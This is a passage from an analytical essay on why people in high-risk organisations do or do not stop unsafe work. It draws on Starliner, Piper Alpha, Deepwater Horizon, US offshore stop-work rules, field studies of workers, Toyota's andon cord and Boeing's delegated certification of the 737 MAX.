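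The separate chain of command did not keep astronauts off Boeing's Starliner capsule. Starliner had serious thruster problems on two uncrewed tests, as the newsletter Payload recalled, but Boeing and NASA declared it ready for a crew. Shortly before the launch, they also learned that the propulsion system lacked the required backup for the engine burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The flaw had been in the design since early development.

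Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on 5 June 2024 for a stay of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station the next day, five of the capsule's 28 thrusters shut down, and for a time the astronauts could not fully control its movement. They and the ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Seven of the eight manifolds carrying helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters, leaked during the mission.

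The astronauts were safe on the station, and NASA had to decide whether to bring them home in the same capsule. Boeing maintained that Starliner could carry them. NASA was less sure, because nobody could confidently predict how the thrusters would behave during the return. Engineers spent the summer firing thrusters in orbit and at a test site in New Mexico. The most likely explanation for the thruster problems was that Teflon seals in the valves had deformed and restricted the flow of propellant, some of which had also vaporised. But in February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the root cause was still unknown (Central Florida Public Media, 2026).

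Russ DeLoach, then NASA's chief of safety, said that one of the summer's reviews had produced no formal dissent because there was nothing yet to dissent from, according to The Space Review, an online magazine. Managers had asked people whether they had enough data to make a good decision, and most thought that more work was needed. This was a better question than the one Columbia's engineers had faced, because uncertainty now counted against proceeding. On 24 August Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, announced that Starliner would return without its crew. It landed safely in September, and Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

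### The reviews from inside

NASA officials said afterwards that the decision had been unanimous. The Space Review reported that Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, acknowledged "some tension in the room" but said nobody had been yelling.

Staff gave a different account to the independent team that NASA appointed in February 2025. According to the reporter Joey Roulette, they described yelling, and "defensive, unhealthy, contentious meetings" early in the mission. Both accounts may be accurate, since Stich was talking about the final discussions. A more serious finding for the dissent process was that people saw the leaders of Boeing and the commercial crew programme as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissenting views. According to the findings that SpaceQ reproduced, NASA teams outside the programme felt shut out of critical decisions, while the programme's own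 staff felt overwhelmed by outside advice. A separate technical chain may well produce both complaints, because it brings in people whom the programme did not choose and does not have to obey.

The investigators also found that the programme, the space station's managers and Boeing had overlapping roles, which left it unclear who had the authority to decide. NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, attributed part of this confusion to NASA's failure to declare a mishap, or even a close call, after the thrusters failed. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a news report on the panel's findings. Without one, the panel said, it was unclear for an "excessive" time who owned the risk, and many staff believed that their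 only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. As with Atlantis's foam in 2002, the programme kept control of a problem because it had not been classified as serious. Starliner supports the board's proposal to give independent engineers the power to classify anomalies.

### Schedule and contract pressure

The pressure came partly from repeated delays. Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The investigators thought that years of being close to a launch had tired the workforce and narrowed efforts to reduce risk.

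The contract created a less familiar pressure, because NASA wanted its contractor to succeed. At Thiokol, the pressure had come from managers who wanted to please NASA. The investigators wrote that the commercial crew programme "prioritized provider success over technical rigor". In NASA's statement on the report, Isaacman said that the agency had let its goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during the mission and just after it. Isaacman may have been biased, since he was criticising his predecessors and had twice flown to orbit as a customer of SpaceX, Boeing's rival. But the investigators had finished their work in November 2025, before he took office, and had made much the same criticism.

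Despite these pressures NASA did not put the crew back on Starliner, and it is hard to say how much credit the technical authorities deserve. Managers knew they would need the agreement of officials they did not pay, which probably strengthened the engineers who wanted more data. But they could also bring the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule, although this meant a delay of some months and embarrassment for Boeing. Columbia's managers had believed they could do nothing about a damaged wing. An engineer's objection is much easier to accept when the alternative has such minor drawbacks. NASA had that alternative because its policy was to pay for two providers, which also made it reluctant to give up on Boeing.

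The safe landing does not show that the caution was unnecessary, because another thruster failed on the way down. It was a different type from those that had failed in June, and its failure left that system with no margin for another.

In February 2026 NASA classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, the category it had used for Challenger and Columbia (Astronomy, *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, 2026). Isaacman ruled out flying a crew on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the causes, NASA has fully qualified the propulsion system, and the investigators' recommendations are in place. An uncrewed test was planned for April, but he said he was prepared to postpone it because he did not want to keep setting launch dates that NASA and Boeing could not meet.

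## Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon: authority to stop that went unused

NASA had most of a summer to decide about Starliner, but whoever is in charge of an oil platform may have to decide within minutes. In July 1988 fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people, while two neighbouring platforms kept producing oil that fed the fire. In April 2010 a blowout on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people a few hours after the crew had misread a safety test. In both cases people on the spot had the authority to stop operations but did not use it in time.

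### Piper Alpha and its neighbours

Occidental operated Piper Alpha, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, and sent its oil through a pipeline to the Orkney island of Flotta. Oil from two other platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan, joined the same line. Separate gas pipelines connected both platforms to Piper.

The disaster probably began when operators restarted a pump that maintenance workers had taken out of service. The workers had removed its safety valve and almost certainly covered the opening with a metal plate that nobody pressure-tested. When the other pump failed on the evening of 6 July, the operators knew that the first was awaiting maintenance, but not that its valve was missing. The valve had its own work permit, which was filed in the safety office by trade instead of by location. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that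 gas liquids most likely escaped around the plate and exploded (Macleod and Richardson, 2018, *Piper Alpha*).

| Time | Piper Alpha | Connected platforms |
|---|---|---|
| About 22:00 | First explosion; communications fail | Tartan and Claymore keep producing oil |
| 22:20 | Gas line from Tartan bursts | Both still producing |
| 22:40 | Fire continues | Tartan begins to shut down oil production |
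| 22:50 | A second gas line bursts | Claymore still producing |
| 23:00 | Fire continues | Claymore begins to shut down oil production |
| 23:20 | Gas line to Claymore bursts | |

The explosion ruptured Piper's oil line, and a shutdown valve that should have isolated the platform apparently failed to close tightly. Oil from Tartan and Claymore then flowed back into Piper instead of on to Flotta. It flooded one floor and spilled to the floor below, and the fire heated the gas pipelines until they burst. The first pipeline to burst released about three tonnes of gas a second, and Macleod and Richardson judge that Piper was doomed from that moment.

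Shutting down the gas lines sooner would almost certainly not have saved Piper, because the other platforms could not have burned off enough gas in the time available. Stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference. But Tartan and Claymore would have had to stop it within 20 minutes of the explosion to prevent the first gas line from bursting, and Piper's crew could no longer tell them what was happening. Tartan did not begin to stop its oil until 22:40, which was too late to prevent the burst.

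### What the neighbouring managers could do

British law made each platform's manager responsible for safety aboard, and the managers of Tartan and Claymore could shut down their own production. Writers on the disaster often say the managers waited because they believed they needed permission from their companies onshore. A shutdown would also have been expensive, since restarting production could take days.

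Lord Cullen put more weight on preparation. He found both managers ill-prepared for an emergency on another platform connected to their own, and concluded that the usual selection and training did not guarantee that a manager could take critical decisions under extreme stress. The two explanations are compatible, because a manager who has never rehearsed a decision is more likely to call someone before making it, particularly if his employer will lose several days' production.

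The loss from a mistaken shutdown would still have been small compared with what was at stake. Macleod and Richardson put the financial losses from the disaster at about £2 billion, and the managers could have restarted production if the fire had turned out to be minor. But each manager would have had to explain the lost oil to his own company, while most of the benefit would have gone to people on Piper, which belonged to a different company from Tartan.

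Men on Piper itself also died waiting for somebody else to act. The evacuation plan relied on helicopters, but smoke covered the landing deck within about a minute. Nobody managed to launch a lifeboat. At least 81 men were sheltering in the main accommodation block when it slid into the sea, and all of them died. The 61 survivors got to the water however they could, some climbing down ropes and others jumping from as high as 50 metres.

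Cullen blamed decisions that managers had made long before that night. In a later speech, reported in the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, he said they had rejected undersea isolation valves as impractical and relied on shutdown valves that the first explosion wrecked. He called this "a dangerously superficial approach". Undersea valves might have cut off the fuel without requiring a decision from anyone on Tartan or Claymore.

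His report made 106 recommendations, and the industry accepted them all, according to Energy Voice. Perhaps the most important moved responsibility for offshore safety from the UK energy department, which was also responsible for production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The Columbia board later reasoned similarly when it wanted NASA's safety engineers to have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

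### The pressure test on Deepwater Horizon

BP was drilling the Macondo well with a rig owned by Transocean, which also employed the drilling crew. By 20 April 2010 the well was weeks behind schedule, and the crew were preparing to leave it until BP returned to produce the oil. A third company, Halliburton, had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. The crew would next replace much of the heavy drilling mud, whose weight also held back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. The cement would then have to hold them back on its own.

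A negative pressure test checks whether the cement in a well is sound. The crew reduce the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, open a pipe at the surface until the pressure gauge reads zero, and then close the pipe. If the cement is sound, the flow stops and the gauge stays at zero, but if the pressure climbs, something is leaking in.

The table gives that evening's results from the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The crew took most of the readings on the drill pipe, which runs down through the middle of the well. They took the last one on the kill line, a narrower pipe that leads to the same space.

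| Time | Fluid that came out | Pressure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly after 5 p.m. | 23 barrels, far more than a sealed well would release | Never reached zero, then rose |
| 5:26 p.m. | 15 barrels, when three to five were to be expected | Rose to 773 pounds per square inch (psi) |
| 5:53 p.m. | Three to 15 barrels, depending on the witness | Rose to 1,400 psi |
| From about 7:15 p.m., on the kill line | Less than one barrel | Zero on the kill line, still 1,400 psi on the drill pipe |

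The pressure rise after the first attempt had an innocent explanation. The crew saw that fluid was dropping in the riser, the wide pipe between the rig and the seabed, because a rubber seal at the bottom was leaking. They tightened the seal and topped up the riser, but the pressure climbed twice more, and the leak could no longer explain it. The last reading, 1,400 psi, was roughly what the oil reservoir would have produced if there had been no cement in the well.

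Nobody had worked out beforehand how much fluid to expect, so nobody recognised that 15 barrels was too much. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and although everyone could see the numbers, the crew had no agreed rule for when a test had failed.

### How the crew explained the reading away

The 1,400 psi pressure worried people, and BP's two representatives on the rig, the well site leaders Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, discussed it at length with the Transocean crew. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser supposedly pressed on the rubber seal and passed pressure into the well below. He told them this happened all the time, and the driller, Dewey Revette, apparently agreed.

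Every industry expert the commission's investigators consulted said that no such effect exists. Even if it did, the crew had just released the pressure, which would have removed it. Lee Lambert, a BP trainee, asked about the theory and accepted the answer, although he later agreed that it made no sense.

Vidrine was uneasy enough to insist on another test, this time on the kill line. No fluid flowed for 30 minutes and the gauge stayed at zero, which would have been a pass if the drill pipe had not still read 1,400 psi. Two pipes that open into the same space should show the same pressure. The obvious conclusion was that one of them was blocked, and a blocked pipe reads zero whether or not the well is leaking. The crew accepted the kill line reading without explaining the pressure on the drill pipe.

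BP may have caused the blockage itself. To separate the mud from the seawater, it had used 454 barrels of thick material left over from another job. This was about twice the usual amount, and nobody had tested the material for this purpose. Some of it had leaked below the seal, where it could have clogged the kill line.

Vidrine later told BP's interviewers that he kept talking about the 1,400 psi reading for so long that the crew found it "humorous". By industry practice, he had the final say as well site leader on whether the test had failed, and the rig crew could also stop work if they recognised a danger. Vidrine deferred to what looked like superior knowledge, much as Aghion and Tirole's theory would predict, but that knowledge was wrong.

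The investigators thought the group's wish for consensus had probably obscured who was responsible. They also concluded that the men had assumed from the start that the cement was good, and had kept testing and proposing explanations until they convinced themselves it was. A test is meant to require proof that the well is sealed, but in practice this one would have failed only if somebody had refuted the bladder effect.

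An engineer onshore might have done so. BP did not require its well site leaders to get approval from shore, and there is no evidence that either of them asked for advice. Shortly before 9 p.m. Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer, happened to call from Houston with the well's data on his screen. Vidrine told him there had been problems with the test but the crew had resolved them. The crew were already replacing the mud, and during the last hour they missed several more signs of oil and gas coming up the well. When they finally activated the blowout preventer, the set of valves on the seabed that should close off a well, oil and gas had already passed it.

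It is not certain who persuaded whom, because the Transocean men who took the main part in the discussion died in the explosion and Transocean disputes the account given by BP's witnesses. The three BP accounts agree with one another, and less than a week after the blowout one of the well site leaders was still telling senior engineers that he believed in the bladder effect, according to Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*. He had reason to defend himself, but any of those engineers could have refuted the theory, so it seems unlikely that he was using it as a deliberate excuse.

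The National Academies found that the Deepwater Horizon accident followed from the decision to go ahead despite repeated tests showing that the cement had failed.

### Cost and fear of reprisal

BP was well over budget on Macondo, and hiring a rig of that kind cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. The National Commission's investigators found that BP had no adequate process for checking whether measures that saved time also increased risk. BP's inquiry attributed the use of leftover material in the test to "perceived expediency".

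These pressures help to explain why the well was in such a poor state by 20 April, but they are a weaker explanation for the misread test. The crew spent nearly three hours on the test and repeated it when Vidrine asked. A call to Houston would have taken a few minutes and cost almost nothing, so the lack of one suggests that the men thought they had an answer. Cost may still have made them more willing to accept a reassuring answer, because a failed test would have meant days of repairs.

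There was fear on the rig too. In a survey Transocean commissioned a few weeks before the accident, many of the crew members questioned thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. This is a serious warning about the rig but weaker evidence about the test, because the survey asked people about their colleagues' fears, and about reporting hazards, which is not quite the same as stopping a job. No surviving witness to the test has said they recognised that the well was leaking and kept quiet.

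### The emergency disconnect

After the explosions on Deepwater Horizon, the danger was obvious, but it was unclear who was in command. The rig had an emergency disconnect system designed to seal the well and release the rig from it. Chris Pleasant, who was responsible for the equipment on the seabed, went to the bridge to activate it. By his account, the captain, Curt Kuchta, told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting.

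Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's installation manager, was in charge of the Deepwater Horizon while it was attached to a well, and the captain took over when it was moving or in an emergency. During the blowout both conditions applied, and people on the bridge were unsure whose permission they needed to disconnect the rig from the well. Witnesses disagreed about whether Chris Pleasant, the subsea supervisor, waited for permission before pressing the emergency disconnect button.

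The delay may have made no difference. The rig did not disconnect, probably because the explosions had already damaged its links to the equipment on the seabed. If the system had been intact, a minute's argument about permission could have determined whether the rig escaped.

BP's onshore staff were also confused about authority. After a reorganisation separated engineering from operations, a BP manager sent a message, quoted by Bartlit Beck, in which he complained of chaos and asked, "What is my authority?" The investigators thought the reorganisation had affected decisions in the weeks before the blowout.

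### Permission, recognition and willingness

People may fail to stop dangerous work because they lack permission or believe they lack it, because they do not recognise the danger, or because they recognise it but fear punishment or the consequences of being wrong. These cases look the same from outside because the work continues in all of them.

On Deepwater Horizon, permission to act was a problem only after the explosions, when Pleasant knew exactly what he wanted to do. During the pressure test, the crew did not recognise that the test had failed, so another card telling them they could stop the job would have done little. They needed a written definition of a failed test, an estimate of how much fluid to expect, and an engineer who had not spent the evening in the same room.

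Tartan and Claymore are harder to classify. Their managers knew Piper was in trouble, but may not have known that their own oil was making it worse. If they believed they needed permission to stop, clearer authority would have helped. If they knew they could stop but were reluctant to lose production, an assurance that nobody would blame them for a false alarm would have been more useful. A rule requiring them to shut down whenever they lost contact with a connected platform would have covered all these possibilities, because they could have followed it without diagnosing the problem or making a telephone call.

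The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had recognised the danger and said so, and their managers overruled them. A firm that treats every failure to stop as a lack of courage, or every one as a lack of training, will fix the wrong thing about half the time. (Researchers who have studied workers directly have more to say about why they do not stop.)

### The US stop-work rules

In April 2013 the US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), added several sections to its safety-management rules, including one on stopping work and one on who is in command. Section 250.1930 requires companies to give everyone, including contractors, the authority to stop work when there is an imminent danger. Including contractors matters on a rig like Deepwater Horizon, where most of the crew did not work for the company that owned the well.

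The rule makes stopping a responsibility as well as a right. According to the eCFR, companies must teach the procedure to all new personnel, review it at every safety meeting, and include it in the written hazard analysis for each job. Whoever is in charge of the work must ensure it stops in an orderly way, because abandoning a task halfway can be dangerous.

Under section 250.1931, everyone aboard a facility must know at all times who holds ultimate work authority, including when the role passes to someone else. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective. When a drilling rig is attached to another facility, or several facilities work close together on one operation, one person must have authority over all of them.

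This rule directly addresses the confusion on Deepwater Horizon's bridge. A similar rule in the North Sea would probably not have helped Piper Alpha, because Tartan and Claymore were miles away and connected to it only by pipelines.

The stop-work rule would have helped less with the pressure test. A well with failed cement is clearly an imminent danger, but the crew must first recognise that the cement has failed, and a general right to stop work does not help them interpret the pressure readings. Separate US drilling rules now help with that by requiring companies to include their test procedure and pass criteria in their permit applications.

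BSEE can issue violation notices and civil penalties for a deficient safety programme, and can begin proceedings to disqualify a company from operating offshore. An accredited outside firm must lead an audit of the programme every three years. An audit can establish that workers have had the training and know who is in charge, but it is much less able to find occasions when somebody should have stopped a job and didn't.

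The effect of the rules is also hard to judge. Companies must keep records of stop-work training for two years and put each decision to resume work in writing, but neither section requires them to count the stops or report how many were justified. Even if they did, a low number could mean either that work was safe or that workers were afraid to stop it. Accident figures would not settle the matter either, because major blowouts are rare and regulators also changed other drilling rules after 2010.

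Both sections were still in force in August 2026, with the same wording as in 2013. *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register that June, amended neighbouring sections as part of an update to the industry standards that companies must follow. A broader revision may come, as BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a proposal to adopt a newer industry standard for safety management, change the audit requirements and cover cybersecurity. The proposal's summary does not mention stop-work authority.

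## How workers decide to stop: field studies

A worker with stop-work authority may still finish a job that he thinks is unsafe. Few researchers have asked workers why, and fewer have watched them decide. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, worked on one study of each kind. The study that relied on workers' accounts found that stopping could be hard, while the crews observed in the other study stopped work on most days.

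### What gas workers told researchers

Many organisations give workers a document, often called an "Authority to Stop an Unsafe Task". Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) studied what helped or hindered people in using it. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, they held ten focus groups with people in various jobs in the liquefied petroleum gas industry.

Workers gave breaches of procedure, their own or someone else's, as one reason for stopping. Obstacles included disagreement with others about the risk, fear of how they would respond, and doubt that anyone would find the worker credible. Experience and job security also affected workers' decisions. David Provan, one of the researchers, said in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that having to explain a stop to a supervisor or ring a call centre was another barrier.

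Procedures and the authority document helped because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping. Support from managers and the team also helped. Some stops were milder than a flat refusal, such as transferring the unsafe job to somebody else. Weber and colleagues concluded that stopping depends on these circumstances as well as on the worker's willingness.

Focus groups have an obvious weakness here, because workers who fear their colleagues' reactions may not admit it in front of them. Provan also acknowledged that the researchers never saw anyone decide to stop. People asked about stopping for safety probably remember the difficult occasions and forget routine ones, such as putting off a job until someone arrived to help.

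### Crews who stopped most days

In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) reported on three months Jop Havinga spent at a water utility. He rode with six maintenance crews, ten operators in all, who repaired burst mains and leaking pipes. Some operators worked alone with a truck of tools, and others worked in pairs with an excavator. A scheduling office sent them from job to job.

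Havinga came to study the utility's safety paperwork, but became interested in stopping after he overheard two fairly new operators discussing how often they should stop. Operators working alone handed over all or part of the work on almost half their jobs, sometimes after only looking at the site. Pairs stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average.

In the cases he saw, crews stopped for one of these reasons:

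- they lacked the best tools for the job;
- the job needed a bigger crew;
- it would outlast their shift;
- it would cut off many customers' water at a busy time, such as dinner;
- it was inside a railway corridor and nobody had arranged for a rail observer.

The crews saw these decisions as working out the best way for the utility to get the job done, not as safety decisions. Often the best way was to give the job back to the schedulers with a note of what the next crew would need. The schedulers expected this, because many jobs began with a vague telephone call from a member of the public. Nobody asked the crew to defend its assessment. Knowing when to hand over a job was part of being a good operator, and newcomers shared their experiences of it with each other.

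The high frequency of stops that Havinga and colleagues found depends heavily on their definition. They counted every case in which a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members. This includes postponing a job to keep a street's water on at dinner time, which few safety managers would call a stop. The wide definition is still useful, because a bigger crew with better tools will often do the job more safely, whatever the first crew's reason for leaving it. But the high frequency is weak evidence of how often crews stopped because of danger.

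Although stopping was normal in this organisation, the same crews tended to continue when stopping would cause problems for other people. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they carried on. They were also reluctant to leave when customers had no water, or when they had already dug a hole that somebody might fall into. Operators at the most remote depot, who were more likely to hear what became of an abandoned job, talked most about the strain that abandoning a job put on colleagues.

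### Why the checklists seldom stopped a job

Crews had to complete a checklist before common hazardous activities and a vehicle checklist at the start of each shift. If they could not meet a requirement, they were supposed to cancel the work unless they got special permission. Yet Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once.

All but one of the crews said some items on that day's checklists were impossible to meet. Some operators ticked those items anyway, while others left them blank or put a cross. They then did the work in much the same way. One operator estimated that a pair could need two hours to check its truck, trailer and excavator thoroughly. The vehicle checks also covered cleanliness, but the depots had nowhere to wash the vehicles.

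The crews reasoned sensibly that cancelling a job because of an impossible item would delay the repair without making it any safer, since the next crew would face the same item with the same tools.

The railway job was the exception. As soon as the operator confirmed that the site was inside the rail corridor, he phoned the scheduling office and his supervisor to say he needed a rail observer. He had not opened the checklist, because he already knew the rule. Unlike the impossible items, this requirement could change how the job was done, because the utility could arrange an observer and make the work safer.

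A manager who saw only the completed forms would have learned little of this. Crews given impossible items may also learn to pay less attention to the rest of the list, although the study did not test that.

### Permission or another way to do the job

Most employers who want workers to stop unsafe jobs start by issuing a policy that gives them permission. They often ask workers to sign a pledge, and sometimes train them to be more assertive with superiors. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, a trade magazine article, made the case for this approach. Cascade Environmental, a drilling and clean-up company, reported about 30 stops a year and rewarded good ones with "Cascade Coins". Baker Hughes, an oil and gas services company, said its employees had stopped work on customers' wells 50 times in one year because of process safety risks, such as those that can lead to a blowout. That was 84%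 more than the year before, which implies about 27 stops that year.

These numbers are hard to interpret. A rise could mean that workers had grown bolder, that they faced more hazards or that managers had started to count more carefully. One pair of water operators, who stopped work more than once a week, would have recorded about as many stops in a year as Baker Hughes did on all its customers' wells, mostly because the two counted different things as stops.

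The evidence for assertiveness training is mixed. Havinga and colleagues cited research in which trained aircrew became more willing to challenge superiors during exercises. Reviews of the wider programmes that include such training had not found an improvement in safety. That is a reason for doubt, but accidents are so rare that a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

A policy can also remove only some of the reasons workers keep quiet. A critic quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, a workplace safety news site, called the "authority" an illusion because workers protected from formal punishment still fear that colleagues will shun them or supervisors will overlook their good work. Safety+Health reported that some workers knew another department would have to speed up if theirs slowed down.

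Havinga instead proposes giving workers another way to get the job done, preferably one they can arrange themselves. If a company worries that crews will carry on working after finding asbestos, for example, it can set up a team that takes over asbestos jobs. A crew that finds asbestos can then call the team without accusing anyone of running an unsafe site.

This is good advice, but the study gives weaker grounds for dropping the policies. It covered one utility and had no comparison group, and local supervisors chose which crews Havinga visited. The operators also said that people took them seriously when they stopped, and that colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue had not suffered for it. An alternative crew would be little use to an operator who expected to be punished for calling it. On the podcast, Havinga said he expected every organisation to have both easy and difficult decisions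 to stop.

Neither side can yet show that its approach prevents accidents. The two studies did not measure accidents, and *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide from the American trade union United Steelworkers, noted that there were few studies of stop-work programmes in the United States. A better test would add a specialist crew at some depots and not at others, then compare handovers and injuries. It would need many depots, because serious injuries are rare.

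### Pledges and blame

Employers can also use stop-work pledges against the workers who sign them. After an accident, an employer can ask why a worker who had promised to stop whenever a job was unsafe did not do so. Havinga and colleagues observed that stop-work policies often oblige workers to stop and provide a means of holding them accountable.

The United Steelworkers supports stop-work authority but says employers must not use it to shift responsibility. The union wants contracts to forbid blaming a worker who failed to stop work. It also regards stopping work as a backstop for when the employer has failed to remove or control the hazard.

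However, an obligation to stop can also protect workers. It is easier to tell an impatient supervisor "I have to stop" than "I would like to stop", and the gas workers valued having a document to cite. The union's proposal keeps most of this benefit. A worker could still cite the duty to stop, but the employer could not use it against him later. The proposal would not protect him from a manager who finds some other pretext.

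Under a 2021 agreement at the Delaware City refinery, which the union reprinted, a worker who stops a job keeps his pay, seniority and benefits even if the hazard turns out not to exist. If he and his supervisor cannot agree, the dispute goes up through the department manager and the local union president to the refinery manager.

### Carrier decks and Toyota's cord

Some organisations give workers the authority to stop operations as part of their ordinary work. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. It reports that, despite the Navy's strict hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend flying immediately, without asking a superior. Officers might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated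 him in public if he was right. The study did not compare ships with and without this practice, so its effect on accidents is uncertain.

Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992) describes how assembly workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant used a cord that ran along the line. A worker who notices a problem, such as a part that will not fit, pulls the cord. A light flashes, music plays and the workstation's number appears on an overhead board. The line keeps moving while the team leader hurries over and asks what is wrong. If the leader can fix the problem on the spot, he pulls the cord again to cancel the alarm. If the alarm is still on when the line reaches a marked point, where every worker has finished the current task, the line stops.

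On average, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Because most pulls got the worker a second opinion at almost no cost, Toyota can have its workers report even weak suspicions. In an invented example, stopping the line costs $5,000 and a missed defect costs $50,000. If every pull stopped the line, pulling the cord would be worthwhile only when the chance of a defect was above 10%. If one pull in 12 stops the line, the average pull costs about $417, and pulling is worthwhile at any chance above about 0.8%.

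Toyota's cord puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the line running. A worker who pulls it has to notice something odd, but does not have to show that the car is defective. The line then stops unless the team leader intervenes. By contrast, when engineers asked for photographs of the space shuttle Columbia's wing, the flight could continue without anyone answering them.

### From a job to a whole product

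Water crews and assembly workers can stop easily partly because nobody is well placed to contradict them. The water crew can see the hole and the scheduler in the office cannot, so the crew has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. An engineer who wants to halt a launch or a product usually faces managers who have seen the same test results and drawn their own conclusions. She therefore has to explain her decision, and not having to do so was one of the things that made stopping easier for crews at the utility.

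An engineer may also have had very little practice at halting a product. A water operator who stops jobs every week soon learns which stops were worthwhile, and a mistaken stop means a second trip. Few engineers try to halt a launch more than once or twice in a career, and those who succeed may never find out whether they were right.

The hazards differ too. In the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018), Donald Holmstrom, a former official of the US Chemical Safety Board, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns falls and similar injuries, while process safety concerns failures of a whole system that can kill many people at once. A worker can see an unguarded hole, but the crew of Deepwater Horizon had to interpret a pressure reading. A company whose workers readily stop for personal safety hazards may still miss process safety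 hazards.

According to United Steelworkers, workers who recognise a danger are still especially reluctant to shut down a major unit of a refinery or chemical plant, because its processes are interconnected and a shutdown can be expensive. In the National Academies' *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting* (2018), a county official explained that California's refinery rules allow any employee to refuse a dangerous task, but an employee who thinks a whole process is unsafe may only recommend shutting it down. The qualified operator in charge of the unit can then order the shutdown without asking management. This leaves the decision with somebody who knows the equipment and avoids giving hundreds of people a veto.

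The Starliner case suggests that Havinga's point about alternatives also applies to large decisions. But another way to finish the job helps only if whoever makes the final decision will accept it, and Challenger's managers would not wait for warmer weather.

Toyota's most useful practice to borrow is probably the interval between raising an alarm and stopping the line. An organisation could let any engineer call for a quick independent check of a product, and hold the product if nobody has cleared the concern before the next irreversible step. Most checks would end without a halt, so engineers could ask for them on weak evidence. But the person clearing the concern would need to be free of pressure to meet the delivery date. Toyota's team leaders also work under pressure to keep the line moving. A leader who wrongly cancels an alarm may let through a faulty car, while the same mistake with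 a spacecraft could kill the crew.

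## Boeing's 737 MAX: engineers who certify their own employer's aircraft

In the United States, many of the people who check whether a new airliner meets the safety rules work for the company that builds it. They approve designs and aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under an arrangement called delegated certification. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in May 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two aircraft.

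### How delegated certification works

The FAA must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly the model, and each aircraft that leaves the factory then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the work for both approvals. Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which some of its employees act as the FAA's "authorised representatives".

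To certify a design, Boeing proposes a plan that lists the rules for each system and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to Boeing. For the findings left to Boeing, a Boeing representative reads the results and signs a statement that the system complies. A representative who is not satisfied can refuse to sign.

The representatives stay on Boeing's payroll, and many also do ordinary engineering work for the company. A Boeing vice president, Elizabeth Pasztor, was the ODA's lead administrator while Boeing developed the MAX. A representative with a concern normally took it to the ODA's managers at Boeing, who dealt with an FAA office near Seattle. According to World of Aviation, that office had 47 employees to oversee about 1,500 representatives. A Boeing representative who refused to sign lacked the financial independence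 of NASA's technical authorities, because the company whose product he was holding up set his pay.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work. Boeing's engineers know its designs better than an inspector could. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. US aviation had also become extremely safe while the FAA was delegating. But the FAA could still use Boeing's engineers without letting Boeing's managers decide their pay and promotion.

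Delegation also left the FAA dependent on what Boeing told it. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the MAX, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software involved in both crashes until after the first crash. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept the formal authority, but Boeing had much of the real authority.

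### The survey of November 2016

In November 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height, Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA. A whistleblower later gave Congress the results. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that 39% of the more than 520 respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules, and confusion from being both Boeing's expert on a subject and the FAA's representative.

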